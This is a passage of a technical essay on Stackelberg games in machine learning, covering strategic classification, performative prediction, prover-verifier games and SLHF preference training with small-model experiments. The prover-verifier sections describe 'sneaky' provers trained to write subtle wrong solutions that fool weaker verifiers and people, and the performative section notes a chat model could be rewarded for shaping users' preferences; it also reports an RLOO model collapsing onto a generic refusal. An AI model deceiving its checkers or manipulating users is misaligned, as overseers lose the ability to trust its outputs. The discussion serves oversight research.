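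von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a result that does not depend on how ties break. They compare the whole range of payoffs the Leader might get from committing with the range it might get in Nash equilibria, and show that the first is at least as favourable. The same holds for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. The result has conditions that many training set-ups do not meet:

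- There must be two players. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more.
- The Leader must be able to commit to any probability mix, and the Follower must see only the mix. Committing to Rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every time.
- The Follower must best-respond.

SLHF fails the second condition, so the Leader can lose votes by moving first, as it does with the 100 annotators. A developer who adopts SLHF accepts this loss in exchange for a response that does better against an informed reply.

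Partial commitment can also hurt the Leader. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies a Leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions and remains free to choose within the set. If the sets divide the possible actions into separate intervals, the Leader's payoff lies between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the Leader's payoff can fall below its worst payoff from simultaneous play. A developer who publishes how it will weight annotators but keeps the right to discard some of their answers has made a partial commitment, so von Stengel and Zamir's theorem doesn't guarantee that the announcement helps.

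### Finding the best commitment

In 2006, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute an optimal mixed commitment in a two-player game whose payoffs fit in a table. For each of the Follower's moves, the algorithm considers the mixes to which that move is a best response and finds the one with the highest payoff for the Leader. It then keeps the best of these mixes. In the two-by-two game, Right is a best response when d is at least 0.5, and the most the Leader can then get is 2.5. Left is a best response when d is at most 0.5, which gives the Leader at most 1, at d = 0, so the algorithm keeps the mix that gives 2.5.

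Each step is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve these in time that grows polynomially with the size of the table. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for computing a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, which Conitzer wrote with Dmytro Korzhyk in 2011, merges the programs into one. The merged program has the constraints of a correlated equilibrium, except those that keep the Leader from deviating. Removing constraints cannot lower the Leader's best achievable payoff, so commitment gives the Leader at least as much as any correlated equilibrium.

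The algorithm assumes optimistic tie-breaking and a Follower who never errs. Gan and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, even closely approximating a robust commitment is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm would also solve a large class of problems for which none is known. Their exact method takes time exponential in the number of Follower moves, so it suits games where the Follower has few moves. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) shows that in games with several stages, computing the best commitment is NP-hard when both players are fully rational. It can remain NP-hard against a Follower who looks only two moves ahead, even though such a Follower is easier to beat.

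*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) lets the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. The two-player problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but with more players, when only the leader commits, it becomes NP-complete. Even the two-player algorithm is impractical for language models, because the payoff table would need a row for every possible response. It is still useful for checking a training method on a small game with a known answer.

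### What security games have tested

Security agencies have used these methods. The ARMOR system randomised security at Los Angeles International Airport, IRIS scheduled US federal air marshals, and PROTECT planned patrols for the US Coast Guard. According to Rahman and colleagues, PROTECT was the first deployed system to use quantal response.

An attacker who watches an airport sees a sample of patrols, not the probabilities behind them, and may not watch at all. The defender therefore doesn't know whether it is playing a Stackelberg game or a simultaneous one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) investigates when this uncertainty matters. As Conitzer summarises the main result, each of the defender's optimal commitments is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, provided that a patrol able to protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it.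 Under this condition, the defender can use its Stackelberg schedule without knowing whether the attacker has seen it. Practical constraints can easily break the condition, as in Guo and colleagues' example, where a patrol must cover whole routes.

Preference training offers no such assurance in general, since the best policy for the 100 annotators depends on what the Follower sees.

The deployments show that organisations can compute a random schedule and follow it. Attacks are too rare to show whether attackers best-respond, so the evidence about their behaviour comes mainly from laboratory experiments. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments with human subjects that support the quantal model. The same experiments showed that MATCH, which limits the damage from deviations without predicting them, can do better when the quantal model's parameters are wrong.

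### Matching the concept to the Follower

For a Follower trained with a KL penalty, the developer knows both τ and the reference policy, so the weighted quantal response is the natural model of the training target. Training may fall short of this target, since neural networks often settle on local optima. The developer can estimate the shortfall by searching harder for good replies, for instance by sampling many and keeping the best, and use that estimate as δ. A claim that a response survives every reply should be tested against an unpenalised best response.

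The weak or robust version is appropriate when the Follower is an attacker. If the attacker's interests are exactly opposed to the Leader's, the tie-breaking rule makes no difference and a maximin commitment is enough. But an attacker who wants to extract private data may have several equally good ways to do it, some far more harmful than others, and a strong equilibrium assumes that the attacker will choose the least harmful. The quantal model can also mislead when attackers can try repeatedly. The Follower that replied with C only 4 percent of the time would have about an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts.

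The quantal model fits a crowd of annotators better, because people differ and make mistakes, and those who are indifferent will not all choose what suits the developer. Even under a strategyproof mechanism, an annotator whose report doesn't change the result loses nothing by misreporting, so expecting that annotator to be honest is an optimistic tie-breaking rule. A small reward for accuracy makes honesty strictly better, just as moving from 50 to 51 percent makes Right strictly better, and the size of the reward needed depends on how noisy people's choices are. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) shows how a Leader can learn a quantal Follower's payoffs from its choices over repeated play. An estimate from independent annotators would not describe a group that coordinates its answers, so the developer should plan for such a group as it would for an attacker.

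## Using what earlier Stackelberg problems in machine learning have shown

A spam filter stays in place while spammers try messages against it, so its designer is the Leader. Researchers had studied this game, and others in which people or models react to a trained system, for more than a decade before applying Stackelberg games to language models. Their results show what a designer can gain by anticipating the reaction, but the gain often depends on conditions that preference training lacks.

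### Publishing a classifier that people will try to beat

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, cast the filter's designer as Leader and everyone who sends email as a single Follower. The designer chooses the filter's parameters w. The senders see them and turn their usual emails into an altered set D. They lose when the filter blocks their mail, and they also pay for each change, in proportion to the squared distance between the old and new emails. This second cost does the same job as the KL penalty on a Follower policy. The designer solves

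min over w, max over D in BR(w) of C(w, D)

where BR(w) contains the altered sets that cost the senders least, and C is the designer's cost, mainly from misclassified mail. The max means that the designer plans for the worst of the senders' best responses, as in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on samples of 400 old emails from each of four collections and tested them on later mail. Their best filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores the senders' reaction, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It won 48 to 9 against a filter that assumed senders only wanted to cause errors, and 16 to 14 against a filter from the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Modelling what senders want therefore mattered far more than the order of moves. But the spammers in these archives had never faced the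 new filters, so the test shows how the filters coped with ordinary changes in spam and is only weak evidence of how spammers would have responded to them.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the problem a more general form. A "Jury" publishes a classifier f that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). A "Contestant" with features x can change them to Δ(x) at a cost c. The correct decision h(x) depends on the original features. The payoffs are:

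Jury: probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their features only if the change costs less than 2.

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with at least 6 are qualified. Being accepted is worth 2 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 1 without making the applicant more qualified. Everyone less than two points below the acceptance threshold will then raise their score to meet it.

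| Published threshold | Original scores that get in | Wrong decisions | Average cost to a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Above 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 7 | Above 5 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 8 | Above 6 | 0% | 0.50 |

The Jury's best commitment is 8, although 6 would be right if nobody reacted.

A Jury that only refitted its threshold to the latest scores could stop at 7. With a threshold of 6, it would see a crowd of unqualified people at exactly 6 and raise the threshold slightly, and the crowd would follow. At 7, half the crowd is qualified, so the Jury no longer gains by rejecting it. This threshold is a Nash equilibrium, and it places a lower burden on qualified people than the Stackelberg threshold does. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any Nash equilibrium that differs from the Stackelberg equilibrium places a lower burden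 on individuals. The Leader gains its extra accuracy partly by placing a greater burden on people it should have accepted anyway.

How hard it is to find the best classifier depends on what it costs people to change their features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, near-optimal algorithm for *separable* costs, where each set of features has a value and the cost of a change is the increase in that value, if any. The best classifier is then a threshold on that value. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier closely is NP-hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs look unrealistic, because they imply that for any two sets of features, the change is free in at least one direction. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm with a deliberately inaccurate cost function on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network,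 half of them spam. It still beat a support vector machine once spammers did even a little gaming, though the gaming was simulated.

A designer can learn from people's reactions without knowing in advance how hard it is for them to change the features a classifier uses. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner that proposes a new classifier each round, and measures its *Stackelberg regret*, the gap between the learner's average loss and the loss from the best fixed classifier, counting how people would have responded to that classifier. Preference training needs the same kind of comparison, because scoring two reward models on the same stored responses leaves out the different responses that each would have trained the policy to give.

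The threshold example also works only if gaming substantially lowers a person's payoff. If each added point lowered it by 0.4, people would raise their scores by up to five points, and the Jury would need a threshold of 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Annotators may lose nothing by misreporting their preferences, and the developer has no record of their original preferences to use as h(x). The developer is in a better position when the Follower is a policy, because the developer sets the KL penalty.

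### When the slower side leads

A designer who updates quickly can lose the role of Leader. Ride-sharing drivers have sometimes logged off together to make supply look scarce, then logged back on once the pricing algorithm raised fares. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* treats these drivers as the Leader because they can plan around the platform's reaction.

The paper's regression example shows how this can help both sides. A decision-maker predicts an outcome from a feature x with mean zero and variance one. Without gaming, the outcome equals x. The prediction is θx, and the decision-maker's loss is half the average squared error. People want high predictions, and each person can shift x by up to 2.

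If the decision-maker leads, people shift x by the full 2. The loss is then ½[(1 − θ)² + 4θ²], which is lowest at θ = 0.2. At that value, the decision-maker's loss is 0.40 and people raise their predictions by 0.40.

If people lead with a shift of m, the decision-maker responds with θ = 1/(1 + m²), so people's predictions rise by m/(1 + m²). This rise is largest at m = 1, where people gain 0.50 and the decision-maker loses only 0.25. People don't shift further because the decision-maker would then put less weight on the feature.

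The decision-maker's benefit in this model depends on the prediction having no constant term. With a constant term, the decision-maker could subtract the common shift and predict perfectly in either order.

Developers who often refit a reward model to new annotations may be in the platform's position, because a coordinated group of annotators could choose its reports to influence the next refit.

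### Models that change their own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such cases without specifying why the data change. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on a data point z. The *performative risk* is the loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

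PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model minimises this risk. A *performatively stable* model θ_PS has the lowest loss on D(θ_PS), the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The optimal model is a Stackelberg Leader's choice, with the data as the Follower's response. The stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, since the designer takes the data as fixed. In the applicants example, a threshold of 7 is stable but not optimal.

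Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX. With one choice of numbers, the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term is the prediction's effect on the outcome. If the designer starts at θ = 0 and keeps minimising squared error on the latest data, θ moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to 0.25.

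| Model | θ | Predicted heads when X = 1 | Actual heads when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lower risk even though its probabilities are wrong, because its exaggerated prediction pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. This is a reason to be cautious about making a policy anticipate its effects on people. If a chat model can change what users prefer, training that accounts for this may reward the model for making users easier to satisfy. A developer who wants to prevent this has to penalize the influence itself.

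The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the standard condition for retraining to converge to a unique stable point:

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, measured as the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must curve upward in θ by at least γ everywhere (*strong convexity*), and β limits how fast its gradient changes with the data or the parameters. A parameter change of size 1 therefore changes the gradient by at most βε, and because the loss curves by at least γ, the next model moves by at most βε/γ. If this is below 1, each round changes the model less than the last. In the coin example, the distance from the stable point shrinks to a fifth of its previous value each round.

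Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may not converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. When the loss also changes smoothly with the data, they prove that stable and optimal models lie near each other, but this guarantee is weak if the data react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Suppose the data are a single number z = 0.6θ and the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Each round sets θ equal to the latest z, so θ shrinks by 40 percent and approaches zero. The performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.6θ² = −0.1θ², which is highest at zero. Convergence is therefore no evidence that the final model is good.

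Training on older data can help repeated retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on a mix of data from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems, and reports faster convergence in benchmark tests. For example, if people overreact so that z = −1.2θ, and each new model equals the average of its training data, training on only the latest data gives 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and ever larger swings. An equal mix of the last two rounds gives 1, −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46, −0.11, followed by ever smaller swings around zero.

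Iterative RLHF is retraining of this kind, because the policy's responses supply the next round of training data. The lesson about convergence still applies, but the guarantee mostly doesn't, partly because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the network's predictions, so networks with the same outputs produce the same data even if their parameters differ. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also requires a given model to produce the same data each time it is deployed. Users break that assumption if they remember an earlier model or have learned to rely on it.

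### Who should commit, the prover or the verifier

A model can also react to a trained judge by writing arguments for it. In a *prover-verifier game*, a powerful but untrusted prover argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, use yes-or-no problems. The prover always argues for "yes". If y is the correct answer, x the problem and m the prover's message, the two players minimise these averages:

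Verifier: −log p(y | x, m)

Prover: −log p(yes | x, m)

where p is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. A good protocol is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier when "yes" is correct, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when "yes" is wrong.

Anil and colleagues compare all eight possible orders of the prover's choice of strategy, the verifier's choice and the arrival of the problem.

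| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier chooses before both the prover and the problem (two orders) | Equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols |
| Both choose at once, then the problem arrives | A good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover chooses, then verifier, then the problem arrives | The prover's best strategy is to send messages without information |
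| Problem arrives before the verifier chooses (four orders) | The verifier can simply fix the right answer to that problem, so it learns no way of checking |

These results assume that a complete and sound protocol exists within the verifier's abilities.

A small problem from the same work shows why the order matters. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send the true bit or a blank, but not the wrong bit. If the verifier commits to answering 1 only when it receives a 1, the prover's best response is to send a 1 whenever the bit is 1.

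Now suppose the prover commits first. If it always sends the true bit, the verifier learns to answer 0 with certainty half the time, and the prover's loss is then −log 0, which is infinite. If it always sends a blank, the verifier can do no better than 50–50, and the prover's loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so the prover hides the bit. This failure depends on the logarithm. If the prover's loss were the probability of a 0 answer, both strategies would give it a loss of 0.5, and the outcome would depend on how it broke the tie.

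If the prover and verifier move simultaneously, they can stay in an equilibrium where the prover sends only blank messages and the verifier ignores all messages, since neither has a reason to change unless the other does.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on the bit problem and on a visual search, in which a verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, and the prover sent it coordinates. The researchers trained the players towards a Nash equilibrium because finding a Stackelberg equilibrium often required too much computation. They then froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised the prover's messages directly. This is a suitable test of the verifier as Leader because the prover, as Follower, can search for a best response to a fixed rule.

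Verifiers trained against a prover that always argued for "yes" accepted every true case and rejected every false one, except for about 1 percent in the visual task when the researchers optimised the messages directly. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true case but rejected no false ones, so good results with a helpful partner were no evidence of robustness. However, both tasks are tiny, and a valid way of checking was known in advance.

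### Training language models to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, moved the game to grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. They prompt a single prover to be either "helpful", aiming to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or "sneaky", aiming to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. They prove that when provers can use any deterministic strategy, an equilibrium with the verifier as Leader exists if and only if a complete and sound protocol does.

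In each round of training, the verifier first learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the initial prover and from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. The prover responds to a fixed verifier, as the theorem requires, but the verifier is trained only on past attacks, not against the prover's next response. The procedure is closer to performative retraining on old and new data than to computing an optimal commitment.

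In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them, making nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised solutions. Training with a verifier produced about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, but people could still judge the solutions as well as the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

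Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth. At equal size, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. After the initial round, none of the three kinds of sneaky attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two kinds still succeeded until round 4.

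Other findings fit the theory less well. The reward that worked best gave the prover a fixed penalty for every solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not the solution suited its role. This violates a condition of the theorem. A reward that met the condition more closely trained worse, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky roles developed different styles that the verifier could recognise without checking any mathematics. The sneaky prover also became better at fooling people, but the evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Developers could use its solutions to train critics, but the training also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors.

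*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's job. A developer first trains a solver only for correctness, then freezes it and trains a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so the verifier's task is to catch the solver's errors. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar split, partly because training a model to make its working look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

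*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the idea to models that search for evidence before answering. In a simplified game with a helpful searcher, a sneaky searcher and a generator that decides how much evidence to require, the equilibria have an exact formula. The sneaky searcher is central to setting the generator's threshold, much as applicants' willingness to climb sets the Jury's threshold. The full training method replaces the sneaky searcher with noise added to the evidence, which takes less compute but doesn't target the generator's weaknesses as a trained adversary would.

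All these provers train on problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Preferences pose a further difficulty because the right answer depends on how the votes are combined. A verifier could check the claim that 65 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B by counting votes. But it couldn't check in the same way whether A is the right response, since a majority prefers C to A. Soundness has no meaning for that question until the developer chooses a rule for combining the votes.

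## Training two policies that answer in turn

SLHF doesn't need known correct answers, because it scores a response by how many annotators still prefer it after seeing a reply. Pásztor and colleagues define the game with a single formula, solve it exactly for a finite set of responses, and train language models with an approximate version.

### Solving the game backwards

With π(y | x) as the Leader's policy and ω(y' | x, y) as the Follower's, the Leader tries to raise the following quantity, and the Follower tries to lower it:

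max over π, min over ω of E[ p(y ≻ y' | x) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The expectation is over prompts, responses and replies. Each player has its own reference policy and a penalty for departing from it, weighted by τ_L for the Leader and τ_F for the Follower. The Follower's penalty has a plus sign for the same reason as the opponent's penalty in NLHF.

To solve the game, start with the player who moves last. Once the response is fixed, the Follower faces an ordinary RLHF problem, and its best policy is the weighted quantal response from earlier, with the Leader's share of the votes counted as a loss:

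ω*(y' | x, y) = ω_ref(y' | x, y) · exp(−p(y ≻ y' | x) / τ_F) / Z(x, y)

Here Z(x, y) is the sum of ω_ref(y' | x, y) · exp(−p(y ≻ y' | x) / τ_F) over all replies y'. The Leader's policy π doesn't appear in the formula, so the Follower's best reply to A is the same whether the Leader always gives A or gives it once in a thousand tries.

The next step is to work out what each response is worth to the Leader when the Follower plays ω*. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

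log(ω* / ω_ref) = −p(y ≻ y' | x) / τ_F − log Z(x, y)

Averaging both sides over the Follower's replies turns the left side into the KL divergence. Multiplying by τ_F then shows that the Follower's penalty equals minus the Leader's average vote, minus τ_F log Z(x, y). When this penalty is added to the average vote, as the objective requires, the votes cancel and leave the Leader's effective reward:

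r(x, y) = −τ_F log Σ ω_ref(y' | x, y) · exp(−p(y ≻ y' | x) / τ_F)

The sum again runs over the replies y'. The Leader now has an RLHF problem of its own, with r as the reward, and its best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ_L) / Z_L(x)

where Z_L(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If both penalties are positive and the reference policies give every response some probability, each of the two steps has exactly one solution, so the equilibrium is unique.

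Pásztor and colleagues use a different reward in their proof, both in the December 2025 preprint and in the version published in 2026 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They set r to the Leader's average vote against ω* and leave out the Follower's penalty. Formenti and colleagues keep the penalty and derive the logarithmic form for a general class of games that includes SLHF.

Uniqueness still holds despite the omission, because that argument only requires r to be a single number for each response. But the Leader's policy changes. For the 100 annotators, with both penalties at 0.1 and reference policies that give A, B and C equally often, the Leader trained on the logarithmic reward gives A 50 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 15 percent. With the average vote, it gives them 57, 32 and 11 percent of the time.

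Leaving out the penalty can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the first response wins 20 percent of the votes against one strong reply, which the Follower's reference policy gives 1 percent of the time, and 60 percent against every other reply that policy gives. The second response wins 50 percent against every reply. At τ_F = 0.1, the logarithmic reward is 0.56 for the first response and 0.50 for the second, so the Leader should favour the first. But the average vote against the Follower's trained policy is 0.46 for the first response and 0.50 for the second, which would favour the second.

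The logarithmic reward is the correct one for the stated objective. It credits the Leader for a response that the Follower can beat only by moving far from its reference policy. Using the average vote instead produces a slightly different game, which is no longer zero-sum because the Leader's reward leaves out the Follower's penalty for moving away from that policy. A developer who cares only about votes might reasonably prefer this game.

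The Follower's penalty also determines how hard the Leader is tested. The table gives the effective reward for each of the three responses when the Follower's reference policy produces them equally often.

| Leader's response | No penalty | τ_F = 0.1 | τ_F = 1 | Very large τ_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.511 | 0.517 |
| B | 0.350 | 0.438 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.349 | 0.439 | 0.450 |

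With no penalty on the Follower, the Leader's reward is the vote against the Follower's best reply. With a very large penalty, the Follower stays at its reference policy, and the Leader's reward becomes the average vote against that policy. B overtakes A when the penalty weight τ_F reaches about 0.47. A developer who sets a large penalty can therefore get a different answer from the Leader, which amounts to using a different voting rule.

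### StackelbergGDA

The training algorithm is StackelbergGDA (gradient descent ascent). In its simplest form, it keeps a table of probabilities for each player. Each step moves the Leader's table in the direction that raises the objective and the Follower's in the direction that lowers it, then adjusts both so that the probabilities are valid again. The Follower's steps are larger by a factor of κ so that it stays close to its best reply while the Leader changes slowly.

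A table with a row for every possible response is out of the question for a language model. The practical version uses one network for both roles and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the model answer each prompt as usual. This is the Leader's response y.
3. Show the model the same prompt and its own response, followed by the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" What it writes next is the Follower's reply y'.
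4. Ask the preference model for p, the probability that a person prefers y to y'.
5. Update the network once, using a loss that covers both roles.

Using a single network avoids having to hold two large models in memory during training. For a batch of B prompts, Pásztor and colleagues give the loss as

L(θ) = −(1/B) Σ (p_i − τ_L k_L,i) log π_θ(y_i | x_i) + (κ/B) Σ (p_i − τ_F k_F,i) log π_θ(y'_i | x_i, y_i)

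Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and k_L and k_F measure how much more likely the response and the reply, respectively, are under the trained model than under the reference policy. Lowering the first sum makes responses that kept many votes more likely, while lowering the second makes replies that won few votes less likely.

This loss, which is the same in both versions, differs from the objective in three ways:

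- Both k terms are plain ratios of probabilities, whereas the gradient of a KL penalty requires their logarithms. The ratio for a whole response can run into the thousands and would then swamp the votes even at a penalty of 0.001, so this is probably a misprint.
- The Follower's penalty has the wrong sign. As written, it rewards the Follower for moving away from its reference policy.
- The Leader's part leaves out the Follower's penalty, as the proof does.

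With k_L and k_F as logarithms of the ratios, a loss that matches the objective is

L(θ) = −(1/B) Σ (p_i + τ_F k_F,i − τ_L k_L,i) log π_θ(y_i | x_i) + (κ/B) Σ (p_i + τ_F k_F,i) log π_θ(y'_i | x_i, y_i)

The term p_i + τ_F k_F,i now appears in both sums with opposite signs, as it should in a zero-sum game. The gradients Formenti and colleagues use for their own game have this structure. Pásztor and colleagues have released their code, so anyone reproducing their results can check which loss it uses.

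Garrido-Merchán's second gradient term, which accounts for how the Leader's move changes the Follower's, is unnecessary here. Changing how often the Leader gives A doesn't change the best reply to A, so the Leader only needs a Follower that already replies well. This holds exactly only for two separate policies, because when both roles share a network, every update to the Leader also shifts the Follower. Sharing also turns κ into the weight on the Follower's part of a single loss.

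Like most NLHF methods, the procedure needs two generated texts per prompt. Cai and colleagues also list CORY among the sequential methods, but CORY trains its agents to cooperate and exchange roles, whereas the two roles in SLHF have opposed objectives.

### Asking for another answer

After training, a developer can use both roles. The Leader answers first. If the user isn't satisfied, the Follower replies to that answer, then to its own reply, and so on. Pásztor and colleagues call this *inference-time refinement*, because the model produces better answers without further training. They argue that it suits a model that was trained on a whole population's preferences but has to satisfy one person.

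Their example is a symmetric cycle in which a third of users rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. The NLHF policy gives each response a third of the time. A user sees their favourite within two draws with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 56 percent, and within three with probability 70 percent. In SLHF, the Follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. The first three tries therefore cover all three responses, so users see their favourite within two tries 67 percent of the time and always within three.

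A much simpler method, picking responses at random without repeats, does equally well. It also reaches the user's favourite within two tries 67 percent of the time and always within three. The advantage over Nash sampling in this example therefore comes entirely from not repeating answers rather than from knowing which response beats which.

For the 100 annotators, the order of answers matters. The table shows the percentage who have seen their favourite after each try.

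| Method | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the Nash mixture | 34.5 | 55 | 69 |
| SLHF without penalties (A, then C, then B) | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| Random order without repeats | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Most common favourite first (A, then B, then C) | 40 | 75 | 100 |

On the second try, SLHF does slightly worse than a random order and ten points worse than ranking answers by first places. The Follower offers C after A because 60 annotators prefer C to A, although only 25 have C as their favourite. The table doesn't measure one advantage of this choice, which is that C is an improvement for all 60 annotators whose favourite isn't A. Offering B second would please 35 of them but give the other 25 their last choice. The Follower therefore suits a user who wants each answer to be better than the last, while a simple list is better for finding a particular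 answer.

Refinement can also get stuck when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C and 40 rank C over B over A. The Leader gives A. Repeating A gets the Follower half the votes, while B or C would get 40 percent, so without a penalty the Follower repeats A however often the user asks. The 40 people who want C never see it. The Follower receives only the previous answer, not the user's reason for rejecting it. Pásztor and colleagues list the lack of interaction with the user as a limitation and suggest asking users about their preferences as future work.

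A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so "never repeat" is harder to apply to real text than to three labelled options. A developer could still approximate the rule by showing a model its earlier answers and asking for something substantially different. Pásztor and colleagues did not test that baseline. In their repeated-sampling experiments, the competing models draw each answer independently.

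### Tests with half a billion parameters

For their main comparison, Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 conversations that people had rated on five attributes. The preference function is the vote of the five reward models described earlier. A higher rating counts as better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a lower one for verbosity and complexity, so a short and simple answer starts with two of the five votes. The verbosity and complexity models are also the most accurate, at 78 and 65 percent on held-out comparisons, while the other three score between 59 and 61 percent.

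The same five models provided the training signal and judged the results. The tests therefore measure how well each method optimises this preference function, and give little evidence about what people would prefer.

The two competitors were RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that trained on the average of the five rewards, and Nash-MD-PG, the NLHF algorithm of Munos and colleagues. The researchers trained each method for 1,000 steps and chose its settings by how often it beat the starting model. The best learning rate was the highest they tried, and the best KL penalty was the lowest, so a wider search might have changed the comparison. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model in each row to the one in each column.

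| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG | SLHF Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | | 49.7% |
| SLHF Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| SLHF Follower, replying to its own Leader | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| SLHF Follower, replying to the column model's answer | 80.3% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 60.6% |

The Leader ties with Nash-MD-PG. The Follower beats both, but it requires generating a second answer. A second attempt doesn't help every model. When Nash-MD-PG was told to improve its own answers, the judge preferred the new version 49.3 percent of the time. The judge preferred the starting model's revisions 54.9 percent of the time when it revised its own answers, but only about 36 percent of the time when it revised answers from Nash-MD-PG or the SLHF Leader. Training a model to reply therefore made a difference by this judge's standard.

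Pásztor and colleagues conclude from the last row that the Follower can refine the outputs of models it never trained with. But the last two rows are almost identical. Against the starting model, for example, the Follower wins 80.0 percent of the time after seeing its own Leader's draft and 80.3 percent after seeing the starting model's. If the Follower were mainly repairing the draft, a better draft should usually lead to a better reply. The numbers fit the simpler explanation that the Follower has learned to write a good answer whatever draft it sees. Showing it an unrelated draft would help separate the two explanations.

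The results for RLOO also raise doubts about the judge. Pásztor and colleagues found that the RLOO model had collapsed onto one generic message, an apology for being unable to discuss politics, so any model that beat it in this tournament was beating a broken model. The RLOO model still beat the starting model 59 percent of the time. It won about 89 percent of comparisons on complexity and 85 percent on verbosity, which made up for winning only 39 percent on correctness and 32 percent on helpfulness.

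### Repeated sampling and the Follower's weight

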